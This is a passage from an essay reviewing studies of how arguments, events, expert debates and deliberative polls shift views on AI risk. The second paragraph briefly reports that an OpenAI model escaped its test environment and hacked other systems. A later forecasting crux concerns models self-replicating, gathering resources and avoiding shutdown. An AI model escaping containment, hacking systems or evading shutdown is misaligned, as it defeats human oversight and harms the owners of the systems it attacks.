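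A simpler explanation for the low score is that people think extinction by AI is unlikely, which the paper also reports. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the message-testing firm Engagious, supports this. In July 2026 the firm played scripts about AI risk to groups of conservative and liberal Americans, who gave their reactions as they listened. Liberals found the cited warnings from Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

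For the August groups, the firm replaced the warnings with the story of how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Future dangers they might have dismissed as scaremongering now seemed plausible. The firm gives no figures and also changed other parts of the script, so this is weak evidence at best. But if hearing about a real incident changes people's views this much, the low score for existential risk in October 2025 may already be out of date. In both rounds, participants supported specific safety rules, and in July they did so whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe.

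The idea of a missing reference point has had a better test, though on other topics. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, built a system that helps people write a story about their own life after some event. In one experiment, with 1,007 people, one group used the system to write about a 14-month wait for a specialist after cuts to science funding. In another, with 894 people, one group used it to write about a cyberattack on satellites. The researchers compared these groups with people who read an expert's story on the same topic and people who used the system to write about something unrelated.

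| Effect of writing a personal story, in standard deviations | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt, compared with reading an expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk felt, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for related policies, compared with reading an expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for related policies, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

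Personal stories made the satellite and science funding risks feel closer by almost the same amount, but they changed policy opinions much more for satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected this, because satellite security divides people less than science funding does. A personal story about losing control of AI might therefore make the danger feel real without changing what people want the government to do.

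Vivid messages may not be enough to make people feel personally connected to a problem. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) tested messages about climate change in a randomised experiment. Readers felt more concern for the people who would suffer, but no more connected to the problem themselves. A letter from a future child had no meaningful advantage over one from a generic future person.

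### An evening at Harvard

A public event gives people more time with the arguments than a headline does. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

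*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* covers an event that about 180 people attended. Organisers asked them, before and after the event, for the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

The median rose much more, from 50% to 70%, but mainly because of the answer format. People chose one of seven ranges, and the analysis used the middle of each, so moving from the 40–60% range to the next one raised the median by 20 points. Most people (54 of the 89) did not change their answer, while 29 went up and 6 went down.

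| How much people had heard before | Number | Went up | Went down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The remaining person had heard nothing. Newcomers changed their estimates most, as one would expect if the arguments were new to them. None of the self-described experts raised their estimates, but two people account for the fall in their average. All the groups had started with similar estimates, so the newcomers were not simply catching up. However, the organisers asked about earlier knowledge only after the event, and people who had just learned a lot may have decided they had known little before.

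Without a control group, it is unclear how much of the change came from the arguments. People who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may give the answer he would like, even anonymously. The attendees had also chosen a talk with an alarming title, and the share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority was already 93% before the talk and rose to 96% after it. The speaker and his interviewer, Soares and Kestin, also wrote the study, so they were assessing their own event.

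The question also asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Someone who expects governments to step in could answer 80% and still think humanity will probably survive. The answers are therefore not forecasts of what will happen, nor are they directly comparable with those of AI researchers, who did not get this instruction.

An older study found a change of similar size. The Existential Risk Observatory showed 500 Americans and Dutch people one article or video each about the dangers of AI, and their mean estimate of the chance of extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3% (Otto 2023, *Paper Summary*). This study had no control group either. In the studies with control groups, the Zurich experiments found a small effect on the public, while Field's short texts had no detectable effect on AI researchers. A brief warning can probably raise the public's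 sense of danger a little, but these studies give no reliable estimate of how much.

### How long the effects last

All these studies of AI warnings measured people's reactions immediately or within a couple of hours. Evidence on how long such effects last comes from experiments on other political subjects, and their results vary a good deal.

Coppock's *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* covers 18 experiments that questioned people again later. On average, about half the effect remained after ten days. The effects of new information lasted longer than those of a new way of framing a familiar issue. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018), the views of people who read opinion articles shifted by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and the shift lasted at least a month.

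Conversations with a chatbot can also have lasting effects. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with one model remained a month later. Much less remains over a longer period. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with people who had discussed British policy issues by text, typically ten months earlier. The effect of human persuaders, who included champion debaters, had fallen from 7.3 percentage points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

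Repeating a message can make its effect last longer, but the benefit fades. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* followed 2,588 people who had read messages about climate change. A week later, 32% of the effect remained among those who had read one message and 83% among those who had read three. After eight weeks the advantage of repetition had gone, and only 6% to 8% of people were still persuaded. Campaigners may therefore find that a short burst of publicity does not change opinion for long.

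If the Harvard audience's rise of 6.4 points faded in line with Coppock's average, it would have shrunk to about 3 points by late March. The rise might have lasted longer among newcomers, because they were hearing new arguments rather than a new framing of old ones. Kestin and Soares collected no names or contact details, so they cannot follow up with the audience.

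## Long debates between experts who disagree

The Harvard audience spent about an hour on the arguments about extinction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran a four-month discussion of such dangers called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and similar threats. Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, explained in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that people who debate policy on these risks assume they are large enough to matter but rarely say how large. The organisers therefore wanted both groups to give numerical estimates.

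### The 2022 tournament

The tournament ran from June to October in several stages. Participants gave probabilities for events in the next few years and for disasters by 2100, explained their reasons, and had incentives to share their best arguments with the other side. The table shows the median forecasts for 2100. A catastrophe here means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. The figures for all causes come from *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, and those for AI come from Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues' *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, which mainly describes a follow-up study.

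| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts in the last two rows specialised in AI. Their median forecast for extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views.

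Critics thought the discussion had been too thin to change anyone's mind. The blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that participants had to deal with AI alongside a dozen other questions, and that some of the AI experts might never have studied the arguments about extinction. One participant reported noticing nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may not have been typical.

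### Eight weeks of argument about AI

In April and May 2023, before Alexander wrote in July, the institute held a more intensive debate about AI alone. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Each side has to describe the other's position fairly, and both try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

Eleven sceptics took part, nine of them superforecasters and two domain experts. All had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had argued their case well. The concerned group was eleven AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them. Because the organisers chose people for their disagreement, the size of the gap between the groups doesn't show how much experts in general disagree.

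The sceptics read essays on AI risk and questioned specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Everyone argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with a member of the other group, and the two summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Moderators stepped in a few times when the tone became combative. The organisers paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

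Before and after the debate, everyone estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years.

| | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

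The concerned participants' median estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 170 times at the end. The debate explains little of even this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six said they did so because politicians and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously (OpenAI had just released GPT-4). Only one of the six mentioned something that sounds like an argument, a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arrived. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered theirs, not counting one who corrected a typing error.

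The strict definition explains part of the gap, but not most of it. When asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median sceptic said 1% and the median concerned participant said 32%.

### Whether they understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. The simplest was that the two groups hadn't engaged enough or didn't understand each other. To check this, they asked everyone at the end for the three best arguments on each side.

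The concerned participants closely reproduced the sceptics' case that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the arguments for expecting it are mostly theoretical. The sceptics likewise knew that the other side thought AI was progressing fast, that the problem of giving AI safe goals was unsolved, and that companies were under pressure to cut corners. Thirteen of the 22 participants said they were satisfied with the other group, and four were dissatisfied.

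Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against a failure of understanding, which seems about right. However, they judged for themselves how similar the summaries were, and a reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the sceptics' summaries left out the concerned group's first argument, that humanity will survive only if many things go right. The sceptics omitted this argument even though it mirrors their own main one.

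### What a crux is worth

A second possibility was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. If so, they should be able to name events that would bring their views closer together. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas, and the organisers turned the best into forecasting questions. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and what they would think of the risk if it happened.

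Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated two numbers. The *value of information* is how much one person expects to learn from the answer to a question. The *value of discrimination* is how much closer two people can expect their views to be once they both know the answer.

An invented example shows the difference. Ana puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and Ben at 1%. They agree that the risk is 50% if, by 2030, testers find an AI that can escape human control, and zero otherwise. They differ because Ana thinks this finding is 40% likely and Ben thinks it is 2% likely. Ana's estimate has a 40% chance of rising by 30 points and a 60% chance of falling by 20, an average move of 24 points, so she can expect to learn a lot from the answer. Ben's estimate would move only about 2 points on average. But the question is a perfect crux for this pair, because they will agree completely whatever the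 testers find.

Now suppose instead that both think the finding is 20% likely. Ana would go to 40% if it happened and to 15% if it didn't, while Ben would go to 3% or 0.5%. The gap between them, now 19 points, would grow to 37 or shrink to 14.5. Weighted by the 20% and 80% probabilities, that averages 19 again. Ana still learns something, but neither of them should expect to end up closer to the other. Measured in percentage points, a crux narrows a gap on average only if the two people disagree about how likely the event is. It removes the gap entirely only if they also agree about what the event would mean. (Rosenberg and colleagues use a logarithmic scale, which gives more weight to changes among very small probabilities.)

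The best crux Rosenberg and colleagues found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. This was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. They illustrate it with a typical pair, whom they call Blake and Yael.

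| Estimated risk | Now | If testers find these abilities | If they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (sceptic) | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap, in points | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

Blake thought the finding 15% likely and Yael 31.5%, which the researchers combined into 22%. That gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points. Rosenberg and colleagues report 21.5, apparently because they applied the 5% reduction from their logarithmic scale to the original gap. Either way, the best crux is expected to narrow the original 23-point gap by about one point.

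It closes so little of the gap because Blake would barely react to the finding and Yael thinks it only about twice as likely as Blake does. Nearly all of the expected narrowing comes from Yael, who would worry somewhat less if 2030 passed without the finding. Other sceptics would react more strongly. The median sceptic would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but gave the finding only a 1% chance. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% cannot consistently expect it to move much, because a more than 10% chance of it rising above 1% would already put it above 0.1%.

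Most of the other questions did worse, including some popular ones. The median person in both groups would not change their estimate if AI helped the US economy grow by 4% a year, or if the US government required tests before companies release AI systems. Among possible events by 2030, each group would learn most from experts of its own kind changing their minds. If at least three of five named safety researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's would not move. On average, learning the answer to this question would move the groups further apart.

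All these numbers depend on people knowing how they would react to an event, and there are signs that they don't. Concerned participants spent ten minutes considering the possibility that AI would kill people in two incidents of growing size, and their median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe if that happened was 37%. When they spent about an hour on a more precise version of the question, their median estimate was 17%, lower than the one they started with. The event would therefore have raised their estimate according to their first answer but lowered it according to their second. Concerned participants also mostly expected new policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet political attention was the most common reason they gave for changing them.

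### The next thousand years

The remaining explanations were that the groups expected different things in the long run, or that they had deeper disagreements that go beyond AI.

Both the concerned group and the sceptics thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected that some important tasks would still need people and that robots would improve more slowly than software. They also thought society might decide against using the most powerful systems.

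At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the death of half of humanity, and average life satisfaction falling below 4 out of 10.

| When one of these outcomes happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

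These are medians of separate answers, so the columns need not add up. Rosenberg and colleagues count these results as substantial evidence that the groups disagree more about when AI will do serious harm than about whether it will. The evidence is weaker than the bottom row makes it look, because the list mixes very different outcomes. The median sceptic gave a 4% chance that people would misuse AI and make life much worse by 2100, while the median concerned participant gave 2%. For AI deliberately causing extinction by then, the medians were 0.02% among sceptics and 12% among concerned participants. Two people can therefore reach similar totals while fearing different things. Also, nobody has shown that anyone can forecast a thousand years ahead.

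Rosenberg and colleagues base their discussion of the last explanation on observations from the debates, not on a test. Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that a species hundreds of thousands of years old would die out this century, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that humans would go on living safely beside something more intelligent than themselves.

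The sceptics and the concerned group also built their estimates in opposite directions. A sceptic lists the steps needed for extinction and multiplies their probabilities, so five steps with a 50% chance each give about a 3% chance of extinction. Someone from the concerned group does the same with the steps needed for survival, and gets about a 3% chance that humanity survives. The arithmetic is equally sound in both cases, so the result depends mostly on which outcome is treated as the one that needs explaining.

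### Why the disagreement lasts

If both sides weigh evidence in the same way, it is puzzling that they disagree so much. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* summarises a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann about ideal reasoners who start with the same *prior*, the probability a person gives to something before seeing the evidence, and update it by the rules of probability. If they all know each other's current estimates, know that everyone is rational, and know that everyone knows this, their estimates must be identical. Intuitively, when someone as rational as you gives a different estimate, that is evidence that they know something you don't, so you should adjust yours.

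The participants do not meet these conditions. They probably began with different priors, since the sceptics assumed the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many species that died out after more intelligent ones arrived. People with different priors can reach different conclusions even if they agree about the evidence. For example, evidence that is ten times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it isn't would raise a sceptic's estimate of the probability of danger from 0.1% to 1%, and a concerned participant's from 25% to 77%.

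The two groups also disagreed about what counts as evidence. The concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations. In the discussion under the institute's summary, one commenter asked whether the concerned group trusts such arguments on other subjects, because otherwise it may be making an exception for an idea it is attached to. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a theory, because past experience supports the opposite view. The first commenter accepted this but said that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when there is a good reason to make them. He thought the failure of the concerned group's argument to persuade careful forecasters counted heavily against it.

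A member of the concerned group objected that the organisers had picked these forecasters for their scepticism, so their resistance to changing their minds was much weaker evidence than a random group's would have been. This is a good objection, but it applies less to the 2022 tournament, where the organisers had not selected superforecasters for their views on AI and the superforecasters also changed their forecasts little. One of the two domain experts among the sceptics added that people who start with low forecasts can still raise them, and these forecasters mostly had not.

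Social influence is another possible answer, since each group would learn most from its own peers. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly reasonable, because when people whose judgment you trust change their minds, they have probably seen something important. But relying on peers in this way means that each side largely discounts the other's judgment, which removes the mechanism behind Aumann's result.

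In a less flattering explanation of the tournament, Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely about the distant future because nobody would soon prove them wrong. They point out that strong believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts only for the long term, and overestimated how high other people's long-term forecasts would be. This fits their explanation, but someone who sincerely expects the danger to arrive late would also give extreme forecasts only for the long term.

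Moral differences seem to matter less. *Why They Disagree*, which breaks arguments from a popular podcast into their premises, traces the dispute mainly to different beliefs about cause and effect. This fits the 2023 debates, where several sceptics said even a 1% risk would be far too high.

This lack of movement is unusual for an adversarial collaboration. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed 29 scholars who had completed 13 such projects on scientific questions. About 34% reported that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. The survey left out projects that collapsed, so these figures probably overstate how often beliefs change. Scientists can also test their disagreements with a joint experiment, which isn't possible for predictions about the year 2100.

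*Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, a 2025 journal article by Rosenberg and colleagues, covers two studies in which participants had incentives to share their strongest arguments and propose cruxes, according to the abstract on Wharton's *Philip Eyrikson Tetlock* page. Its subtitle refers to "the limits of adversarial collaboration".

### How the forecasts have turned out

Another way to decide whom to believe is to see who has been right so far. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the organisers scored them in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

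Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts. Both groups had been too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts had forecast $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50.

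Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual members of both groups failed to beat simple rules that assume either that nothing will change or that the current trend will continue. The correlations between forecasters' accuracy and their views about existential risk were all close to zero.

Because the correlation is zero, a forecaster's good record on hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons is no guide to the accuracy of their extinction forecast. The AI questions are more relevant, and the results are evidence that the superforecasters misjudged how fast AI advances. But four benchmarks are a small sample, and the 2023 debates suggest that someone who was wrong about speed need not change their estimate of the danger. The sceptics already expected very capable AI this century, but they doubted that it would have the goal of killing everyone or the ability to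 do so.

### Whether events change minds

Three of the concerned participants lowered their estimates because of political attention, which suggests that events might change experts' minds when arguments do not. The institute has been tracking this since June 2025 with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly over three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

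The eighth survey, or wave, was the first to repeat a question from wave 1. The title of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) indicates that both groups had changed their forecasts of when AI will reach certain abilities. That is more change than the debates produced, but the debates were about risk. Forecasts of AI's abilities can change a lot while estimates of its risk stay the same. A repeated survey also cannot separate the effect of events from the effect of everything else the panel read and discussed during the year.

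The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* presents the results of Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that by 2050 an event driven by AI will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The public gave 35%. The superforecasters' higher estimate is striking, but the question has little to do with extinction, since a cyberattack that caused $100 billion in damage and killed nobody would count.

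The same survey asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the threshold the tournament used. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress until 2030 is slow and at 10% if it is rapid. The institute's account gives no matching medians for the superforecasters, so it is unclear from that account whether the two groups have converged since 2022, when the experts said 12% and the superforecasters 2.13%. The new figures also don't show that experts have become less worried, because the panel consists of different people and their estimates depend on a scenario.

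Those scenarios have been controversial since the panel's launch. The Forecasting Research Institute first announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, but it had asked the experts what percentage of panel members would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the best match. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, pointed out that this is not a probability, since someone who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will pick a scenario gives the same answer, 30%, as someone who is 99% sure. The institute accepted the point and corrected its report, according to a note on *Introducing LEAP*.

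The critic also complained that even the "slow" scenario assumed a lot, including AI that can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. One of the report's authors replied that panel members only had to choose the closest scenario, and that some thought the slow one had already arrived. AI progress since then has weakened this complaint.

Wording can matter even more for very small probabilities. In an earlier survey by the institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. It was 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. A difference between 0.1% and 0.12% means very little by comparison.

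Wave 9 closed before the summer's news about AI systems misbehaving, so its results don't reflect how forecasters reacted to that news. They do show forecasters interpreting one event, Anthropic's recent voluntary decision to hold back a model called Mythos, in opposite ways. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU will restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Forecasters who expected an early restriction took Anthropic's decision as a sign that dangerous abilities had arrived, while those who expected a late one argued that governments have less reason to step in when companies restrain themselves.

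## Deliberative polls with control groups

Members of the public who spend a weekend discussing a policy often change their minds a good deal, unlike the experts who debated AI risk for eight weeks and barely changed their estimates. The political scientist James Fishkin began developing the deliberative poll in the late 1980s and ran the first one in Britain in 1994. For his best-known American poll, 523 people travelled to Dallas in September 2019 to discuss subjects such as immigration and health care. Bzdek (2026) recounts in *Can deliberation save democracy?* that Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return to their home countries fell from 79% to 40%. Democratic support for a government bond for every newborn child fell from 62% to 21% after participants had discussed the cost. Democrats and Republicans moved closer on 22 of the 26 proposals that had divided them most.

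Fishkin directs Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which has run several deliberative polls on AI. The lab published especially detailed results for a poll on how chatbots should behave, which it held with Meta, Facebook's owner, in October 2023.

### From the first survey to the second

Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, describe the procedure:

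1. YouGov surveyed about 4,000 adults in each of four countries (Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States) and asked whether they would like to join an online discussion. About a third, 5,476 people, said yes.
2. The organisers invited 3,974 of these volunteers and assigned the other 1,502 to control groups, which got no invitation and no briefing.
3. Participants could read or watch briefings that set out arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee had checked the material.
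4. On 28 and 29 October, 1,545 people met by video in groups of about ten, discussed the proposals and agreed on questions for a panel of competing experts.
5. The participants answered the survey again, as did 1,108 people from the control groups.

The control groups came from the same pool of volunteers as the participants, so willingness to spend a weekend talking about AI cannot by itself explain a difference between the groups. The sample was weaker than usual descriptions of the method suggest, because anyone can join YouGov's panel. For a 2021 poll on climate policy, by contrast, Fishkin's team drew both participants and controls from a panel that NORC had recruited at random.

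### One question as a calculation

People rated most proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). One proposal was that chatbots should use a person's past conversations to offer the best experience, even without informing that person. In Brazil, the participants' average rating fell from 5.08 to 4.02, a change of −1.06. The controls' average rose by 0.09, from 5.75 to 5.85 (rounding explains the missing hundredth). The effect of the forum is the participants' change minus the controls' change:

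−1.06 − 0.09 = −1.15

Statisticians call this a difference in differences. For the same proposal, the four countries compare as follows.

| Country | Participants' change | Controls' change | Effect of the forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | −1.06 | +0.09 | −1.15 |
| United States | −0.97 | −0.37 | −0.60 |
| Spain | −0.70 | −0.21 | −0.49 |
| Germany | −0.91 | −0.45 | −0.46 (not significant) |

German participants became more opposed, but the control group, who had attended nothing, also did, by about half as much. The remaining difference could be due to chance. The first survey may have prompted the control group to think about the issue. Without a control group, the German result would look almost as strong as the Brazilian one.

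The calculation assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without a forum. That assumption is harder to accept for the Brazilian result, the largest effect in the study, because participants there were already 0.67 points more opposed than controls before the discussions began. The question was one of the few on which the Brazilian groups differed noticeably at the start.

### What changed and what did not

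Chang and colleagues made this comparison for 36 proposals in each of four countries, for 144 comparisons in total. They found 30 statistically significant effects: eleven in Spain, eight in Germany, seven in Brazil and four in the United States. If the forum had changed nothing, about seven of the 144 would still have passed the usual threshold by chance. So deliberation did change opinions, but some of the 30 results are probably due to chance, and in most comparisons the study detected no effect.

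After the Brazilian result, the largest effect was in Germany, where support for chatbots taking information mainly from the user's national organisations rose by 1.01 points relative to controls. About half of that came from a 0.53-point fall in support among the controls. In Spain, the largest effect was a 0.99-point rise in support for using past conversations if users are informed and can see and delete their history. In the United States, it was the 0.60-point fall shown in the table. Several effects were zero to two decimal places, including the American effect on support for using past conversations if the user is informed.

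In Spain, participants became more opposed to chatbots secretly using past conversations, but more favourable to the practice if users were notified, and more favourable still if users could also delete the record. This suggests that the discussions gave them a clearer view of the conditions under which they would accept it, which is hard to learn from an ordinary poll that asks whether people are for or against AI.

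Deliberation may also reduce the "don't know" answers that ordinary polls handle badly. The share of German participants with no opinion on whether entertainment chatbots should favour unpredictable, edgy replies fell from 19.2% before the forum to 5.3% afterwards. People learned less about how chatbots work. After a weekend of briefings and expert panels, the share who could say what kind of data language models are trained on had risen in every country, but only to 41% in Germany and to between 21% and 27% elsewhere. These before-and-after figures are not compared with the control groups.

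### Later polls on AI

Meta and the lab held another forum in October 2024, on AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* summarises the results from five countries. Participants wanted to choose actively what an agent remembers about them, and they were less comfortable with agents completing tasks without telling the user.

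Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll on the proposals in Colorado's AI Act, which concerned algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, for example at work, in health care and in housing. Colorado replaced the act with a lighter law in May 2026, weeks before it was due to take effect, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026). The lab's page lists the samples and topics but no changes of opinion. Even with perfect random sampling, chance alone could produce a gap of about 18 percentage points between the 52 Colorado participants and the 67 Colorado controls, and about 9 points between the national groups. The poll could therefore detect a large change among Coloradans but would probably miss a moderate one.

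A month later, Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft took part in a forum on AI agents. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones, but were more open to these if the agent had to get approval before finalising an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that people wanted to be told when they were dealing with an agent, and preferred agents to ask about their culture instead of inferring it from their location or language. Neither account gives the size of any shift or a comparison with controls for these findings, so they show what participants thought at the end but not whether the discussion influenced their views.

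| Date | Where | Participants | Controls | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | 1,545 | 1,108 | Chatbots |
| October 2024 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | about 900 | about 1,000 | AI agents |
| October 2025 | United States; Colorado | 202; 52 | 273; 67 | Colorado's AI Act |
| November 2025 | United States, India | 503 | not given | AI agents |

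None of these four polls had extinction or the loss of human control over AI as a topic. Neither did the lab's forum on wearable devices (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *AI Wearables*) or the Taiwanese poll on reliable information (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments*). The closest topic was whether an agent should need a person's approval. These polls therefore provide no evidence on whether deliberation makes people more or less worried about existential risk.

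The 2021 climate poll offers a hint, since it also dealt with a long-term danger. Fishkin and colleagues, in *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, found that participants became more worried about the climate than controls did. But the climate briefing could draw on a large body of settled science. A balanced briefing on extinction from AI would be harder to write, but it is probably possible, because the two sides in the 2023 expert debates could mostly state each other's best arguments.

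### Whether people converge, and whether they warm to AI

Deliberative polls are best known for bringing opponents closer together, but on AI the evidence is mixed. Chang and colleagues report that people who had used chatbots and people who hadn't generally moved towards each other. In Spain, men were at first about 19 points more favourable than women to letting informed users do as they like with chatbots, including having romantic relationships with them, and this gap narrowed to 12 points. In Brazil, however, the gap between men and women on whether chatbots should be humanlike nearly doubled, from 7.2 points to 13.9. Young Germans moved away from older Germans on whether chatbots may be offensive, although only about 28 of the German participants were under 25. Again, none of these gaps is compared with those in a control group.

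This does not count heavily against the poll, because Fishkin and colleagues expect convergence mainly on questions where people start far apart, and in 2023 few people had fixed positions on how a chatbot should behave. American opinion on AI has since become more partisan. There would be more disagreement to reduce, so the same poll might find more convergence now.

Participants did come away more favourable to AI. The share who thought it had a positive impact rose in all four countries.

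| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% |
| Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% |
| Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% |
| United States | 49.8% | 54.4% |

In the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*, Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, takes this shift as a sign that informed discussion is valuable. That goes beyond the evidence, because Chang and colleagues compare participants with controls on the proposals but not on this question. Many participants tried a chatbot for the first time between the two surveys, and some may have viewed AI more favorably because they liked the chatbot. In the United States, the share who had ever used one rose from 59.5% to 71.3%. Participants became more critical in one respect, as agreement that chatbots repeat the biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points in both Spain and the United States. The 2024 forum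 also found that people in several countries came to see AI as much more beneficial.

### What remains after a year

The best evidence on how long the effects of deliberation last comes from the climate poll. In August and September 2021, 962 Americans discussed climate and energy online, while 661 controls only answered the surveys. Participants' opinions changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions. On many of these, Republican support for climate action rose from about 35% to 55% or more. Fishkin and colleagues surveyed both groups again in October 2022, just before the congressional elections.

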